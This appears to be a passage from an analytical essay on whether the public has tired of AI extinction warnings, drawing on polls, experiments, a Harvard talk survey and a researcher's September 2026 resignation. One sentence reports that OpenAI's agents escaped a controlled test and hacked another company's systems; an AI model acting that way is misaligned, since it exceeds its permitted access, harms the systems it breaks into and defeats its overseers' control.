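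The everyday-activities condition is the most complicated. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has a handful of leading developers and a dozen or two states that matter. People can therefore warn about AI without accusing their audience of anything or asking them to stop driving or eating beef. By the 2009 essay's reasoning, the audience should then be less inclined to defend the existing way of life.

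That advantage may shrink as people come to rely on AI. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), the page for a podcast interview with Soares, suggests that the public turned its attention away from extinction once people were using AI for work, for school and to plan children's birthday parties. If so, people got used to the technology, which is different from getting tired of the warnings.

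The promised benefits of AI are also a serious obstacle. The climate campaigner writes that the case for restraint is much harder to make for AI because nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. Fossil fuels came with no such promise, but they had already given people heating, cars and cheap flights. It may well be harder to ask people to give up things they have than to wait for things they have only heard about.

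AI executives are easier to cast as a hostile source than the coal executives in the 2009 essay. Like them, they may only want to make money, but some have said publicly that their product might kill everyone. In the feared scenario, the AI itself also acts against people, unlike carbon dioxide. Data centres also make the industry visible locally, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, partly credits the backlash against them for the huge audience that one researcher's resignation warning reached that September.

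AI clearly meets one of the four conditions, partly meets another and mostly doesn't meet the other two. Someone who accepts the 2009 essay should therefore expect extinction warnings about AI to get more attention than climate warnings did. The essay's point about polarization could still apply. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that industry-backed political groups attack AI safety advocates as "doomers". However, it also reports that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed the same declaration on AI policy.

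### Extinction talk as advertising

Other critics object to extinction messages for reasons unrelated to fatigue, saying that the messages advertise AI or distract from the harm it is already doing. A 2023 editorial in Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made both complaints. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and competition between nations, and that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

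In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, develops the charge that warnings about AI serve as advertising. He argues that companies that want enormous stock market valuations need to be selling an enormously powerful technology, and that a technology that could wipe out civilization would seem able to do routine work such as answering customers' emails. He thinks a warning can be honest and still help to sell the product, and he doesn't claim that the warnings are false or insincere.

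The charge that warnings about AI are advertising is close to the opposite of apocalypse fatigue, because it assumes that the warnings still impress people. It is also unclear whom the advertising would persuade. Investors may like hearing that a product is dangerously powerful, while customers and regulators don't. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If he is right, the warnings are putting consumers off AI. PauseAI replies to the charge that many of those giving warnings are scientists with nothing to gain, and that AI companies said almost nothing about the risks until May 2023.

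Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies fight regulation by pointing to future catastrophes, much as tobacco companies fought it by calling for more research into harms that scientists had already found. The warnings, he says, distract from discrimination and deepfakes by making them look minor, and they make the companies seem like the only ones who can control their creations. His evidence is mainly that executives began to speak of extinction in 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. That timing is consistent with a deliberate strategy, but also with sincere alarm after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

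Kayser-Bril would have campaigners talk about harms that people can already see, and so would Trippenbach and colleagues. But they would judge a successful campaign differently. Kayser-Bril would consider a law that stopped discrimination by algorithms a victory in itself, while Trippenbach and colleagues would want to know whether it also made a catastrophe less likely.

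## What experiments and polls on AI warnings show

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics such as Kayser-Bril say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. This criticism relies on what psychologists call the finite pool of worry, the idea that people can only worry so much, so a new worry displaces an old one. Kohut explained the 2009 fall in climate concern in much the same way, with the recession as the new worry. If the idea holds for AI, extinction messages would reduce concern about biased algorithms and deepfakes, and a campaign about jobs would reduce concern about extinction.

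Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim that such narratives do distract people, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups read five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present effects on society, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the prose was similar across topics.

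The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not fall correspondingly. In the first experiment, the headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms. The only sign of displacement came in the second experiment, where people who saw the headlines expected present harms to be 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

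This is good evidence against a simple finite pool, but ratings are a lenient test because a participant can rate every risk on a list highly, while a person with one free evening has to choose which meeting to attend. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their main reported results are about beliefs. A legislature with time for only one AI bill can also be distracted even if its voters aren't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly notes that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

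The experiments are relevant to apocalypse fatigue because the headlines still had an effect. By February 2024, when the first experiment ran, Americans had been hearing prominent extinction warnings for most of a year. But these experiments, like the climate ones, tested a single exposure, so they can't show whether the same headlines would have had a larger effect a year earlier.

### A talk at Harvard

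*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded.

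The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. That sounds like more than it was, because people chose among seven ranges and the middle person moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer at all. Those who had heard least about the subject moved most. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.)

| Had heard about AI extinction risk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
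|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern looks like numbing, since the people who had heard the most warnings responded least to this one. A ceiling effect, where someone who already puts the risk at 95% has little room to go higher, seems less likely. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and people's estimates before the talk, and the average starting estimate was about 50%, so most people had plenty of room to move up.

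People who already knew Soares's arguments may have had less to learn from them, just as someone told twice that her train isn't running changes her plans only once. Numbing isn't a good explanation, because survey respondents gave a probability, not a reaction.

That explanation is also incomplete. If the arguments raise a newcomer's estimate by 12 points, people who had heard them before should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers, but they didn't. The effect may fade, or the familiar groups may also have heard good replies to the arguments. The groups are too small to settle this, and the fall among experts comes from two people.

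The audience also chose to be there. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. Anyone tired of hearing about AI and extinction could easily have stayed away, so this study could hardly have found fatigue. The audience also answered the second survey just after hearing one of the study's authors argue for a high number, which may have raised their answers even though the survey was anonymous.

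### Three years of polls

Polls reach people who would never go to such a talk. Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023, and a YouGov poll that November found 43%. *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* (Nanji) reports that the figure had fallen to 36% by December 2024. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. YouGov's December 2024 and June 2025 samples, of about 1,100 people each, have a margin of error of around four points. The ten-point fall between April 2023 and December 2024 is therefore too large to be noise, but the rise from 36% to 37% is within the margin of error.

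The fall came after many prominent warnings, but concern then recovered as the warnings continued. If apocalypse fatigue had caused the fall, concern should have kept falling. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned in 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates became much less worried, overall concern is now higher than in 2023.

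This is only half of the polarization the 2009 essay would predict, and the warnings may not have caused the shift among liberals. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development. Some liberals may have turned against AI because he supports it.

The dip could also have happened because people were hearing fewer warnings. A monthly count of news stories about AI and extinction would help check this. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports that Gilardi and colleagues have examined the volume and sentiment of AI news, with existential risk as one of four narratives. Without such a count to compare with YouGov's figures, the best clue is Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023. That was more than a year before YouGov recorded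 its lowest figure, which suggests that people were forgetting about the subject, not that they had heard too much about it. But search data are a rough guide to what people hear.

Concern about extinction may also just follow people's general opinion of AI. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would be bad for society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, while concern about extinction was recovering. Gallup (2026) similarly describes attitudes to AI improving for two years and then cooling in 2026. Data from Pew Research Center (2026) fit this explanation less well. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, so if warnings were reducing that concern, something else was offsetting the reduction.

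None of these questions measures numbing directly, but the closest is about emotions. The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). People can be angry about AI because of jobs or electricity bills, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of extinction messages. Still, one wouldn't expect anger to rise if the public had stopped reacting to AI.

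### The polls of September 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month in which 73% said AI companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm to society. The same share said developing AI safely matters more than staying ahead of other countries.

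Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 43% from 15 months earlier don't show a rise in fear of extinction, because the questions differ. YouGov asks about AI that *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asks about AI that *could potentially threaten* it. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely might reasonably say yes to Quinnipiac and no to YouGov. YouGov has also found that 41% of people are concerned that "a technology" will end the human race, but that figure doesn't belong in the same series either, because the question isn't specifically about AI.

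The pollsters also recruit respondents differently, with Quinnipiac phoning random numbers and YouGov drawing on a panel that people sign up for. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves opt-in panels out of its comparison of AI polls because they can be badly biased. A bias that stays the same from year to year would distort the trend in YouGov's results less than the results of any single poll, which is another reason to compare YouGov's polls only with each other.

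Other polls that month asked about AI's risks and whether to slow its development. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of this. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said it would be bad.

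Americans were uneasy about AI in the autumn of 2026, but that doesn't mean they accepted warnings about extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. People also tend to say they are concerned about almost anything a poll asks about. In 2023, YouGov reported that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried even more people than AI did.

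### Why one resignation spread so far

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a thread of seven posts on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Lichtenberg reports more than 100 million views within days, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gives a count of 169 million by 13 September.

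Earlier warnings of this kind had reached far fewer people. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in its first two days. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading AI companies since 2023. If each warning drew a weaker response than the last, Coxon's resignation should have been the least noticed of them.

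Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the line he quotes from Leike is about safety taking "a backseat to shiny products". Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", and Coxon said that AI could soon kill everyone. Coxon's message was the bluntest of the three and spread the furthest, as MIRI might have predicted, but much else had changed by September.

Coxon was unusually hard to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon had also left two months before his stock options vested (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). That makes it hard to describe his warning as advertising for Anthropic.

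Readers in September could also connect Coxon's warning to recent news, which Sharma's readers in February had much less chance to do. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, according to Reuters. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

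Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger at data centres. Public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was resigning, and by September more than 70% of Americans opposed having one built locally. The timing fits this explanation, but it fits the incidents just as well, and they also seem closer to what Coxon was saying. Higher electricity bills are a reason to resent AI companies, and may make people glad to share an attack on them, but they aren't a reason to think that AI could kill everyone.

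Lichtenberg also considers an availability cascade, a process described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. The more often people hear a claim, the more plausible it seems and the more they repeat it, so others hear it more often too. This can happen with true or false claims, and a small accident, such as who shares a post in its first hour, can start it. If a cascade occurred here, we can learn little from the view count about how receptive the public had become, and the next blunt resignation might get little attention. A cascade is also roughly the opposite of numbing, because it depends on repetition making a claim more persuasive.

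One case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and several may be true at once. The case does show that a huge audience was still possible after a long run of earlier warnings, but not that the audience changed its mind. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which is within the margin of error. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March.

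Politicians reacted more visibly. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. These reactions may matter more than a few points in a poll to an organisation such as MIRI, which mainly wants to reach policymakers.

### Belief without priority

Even people who accept the warning may not do much about it. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in late May and early June said human extinction because of AI was likely. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% of all respondents said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

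If 25 of the 27 percentage points come from people who didn't name AI as a top issue, about 2 points remain, so roughly 7% of those who expect extinction did name it. Among everyone else, the figure is between 5% and 6%. Both numbers are approximate because of rounding, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have made people hardly more likely to treat it as a political priority.

This looks like inattention, much as in the climate polls of 2009. It could also be helplessness, since someone who thinks extinction is likely and that no politician can prevent it has little reason to make it a voting issue. The poll can't distinguish the two. Respondents could also give only two answers, which lowers the share choosing any issue that competes with the cost of living. The Argument polled voters before the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation, so the 6% may be out of date.

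Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's political data, thinks that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares the issue to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

Data centres are a part of AI that people can already see from their homes. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict building. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey he cites, 77% of respondents worried about rising electricity rates.

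That contrast supports Trippenbach and colleagues, who expected near-term harms to mobilize people better than extinction. But people who oppose a data centre also have a particular building to stop, and state or local officials who can stop it. People who fear extinction have no such target in their own town, so the contrast doesn't show what they would do if they had one.
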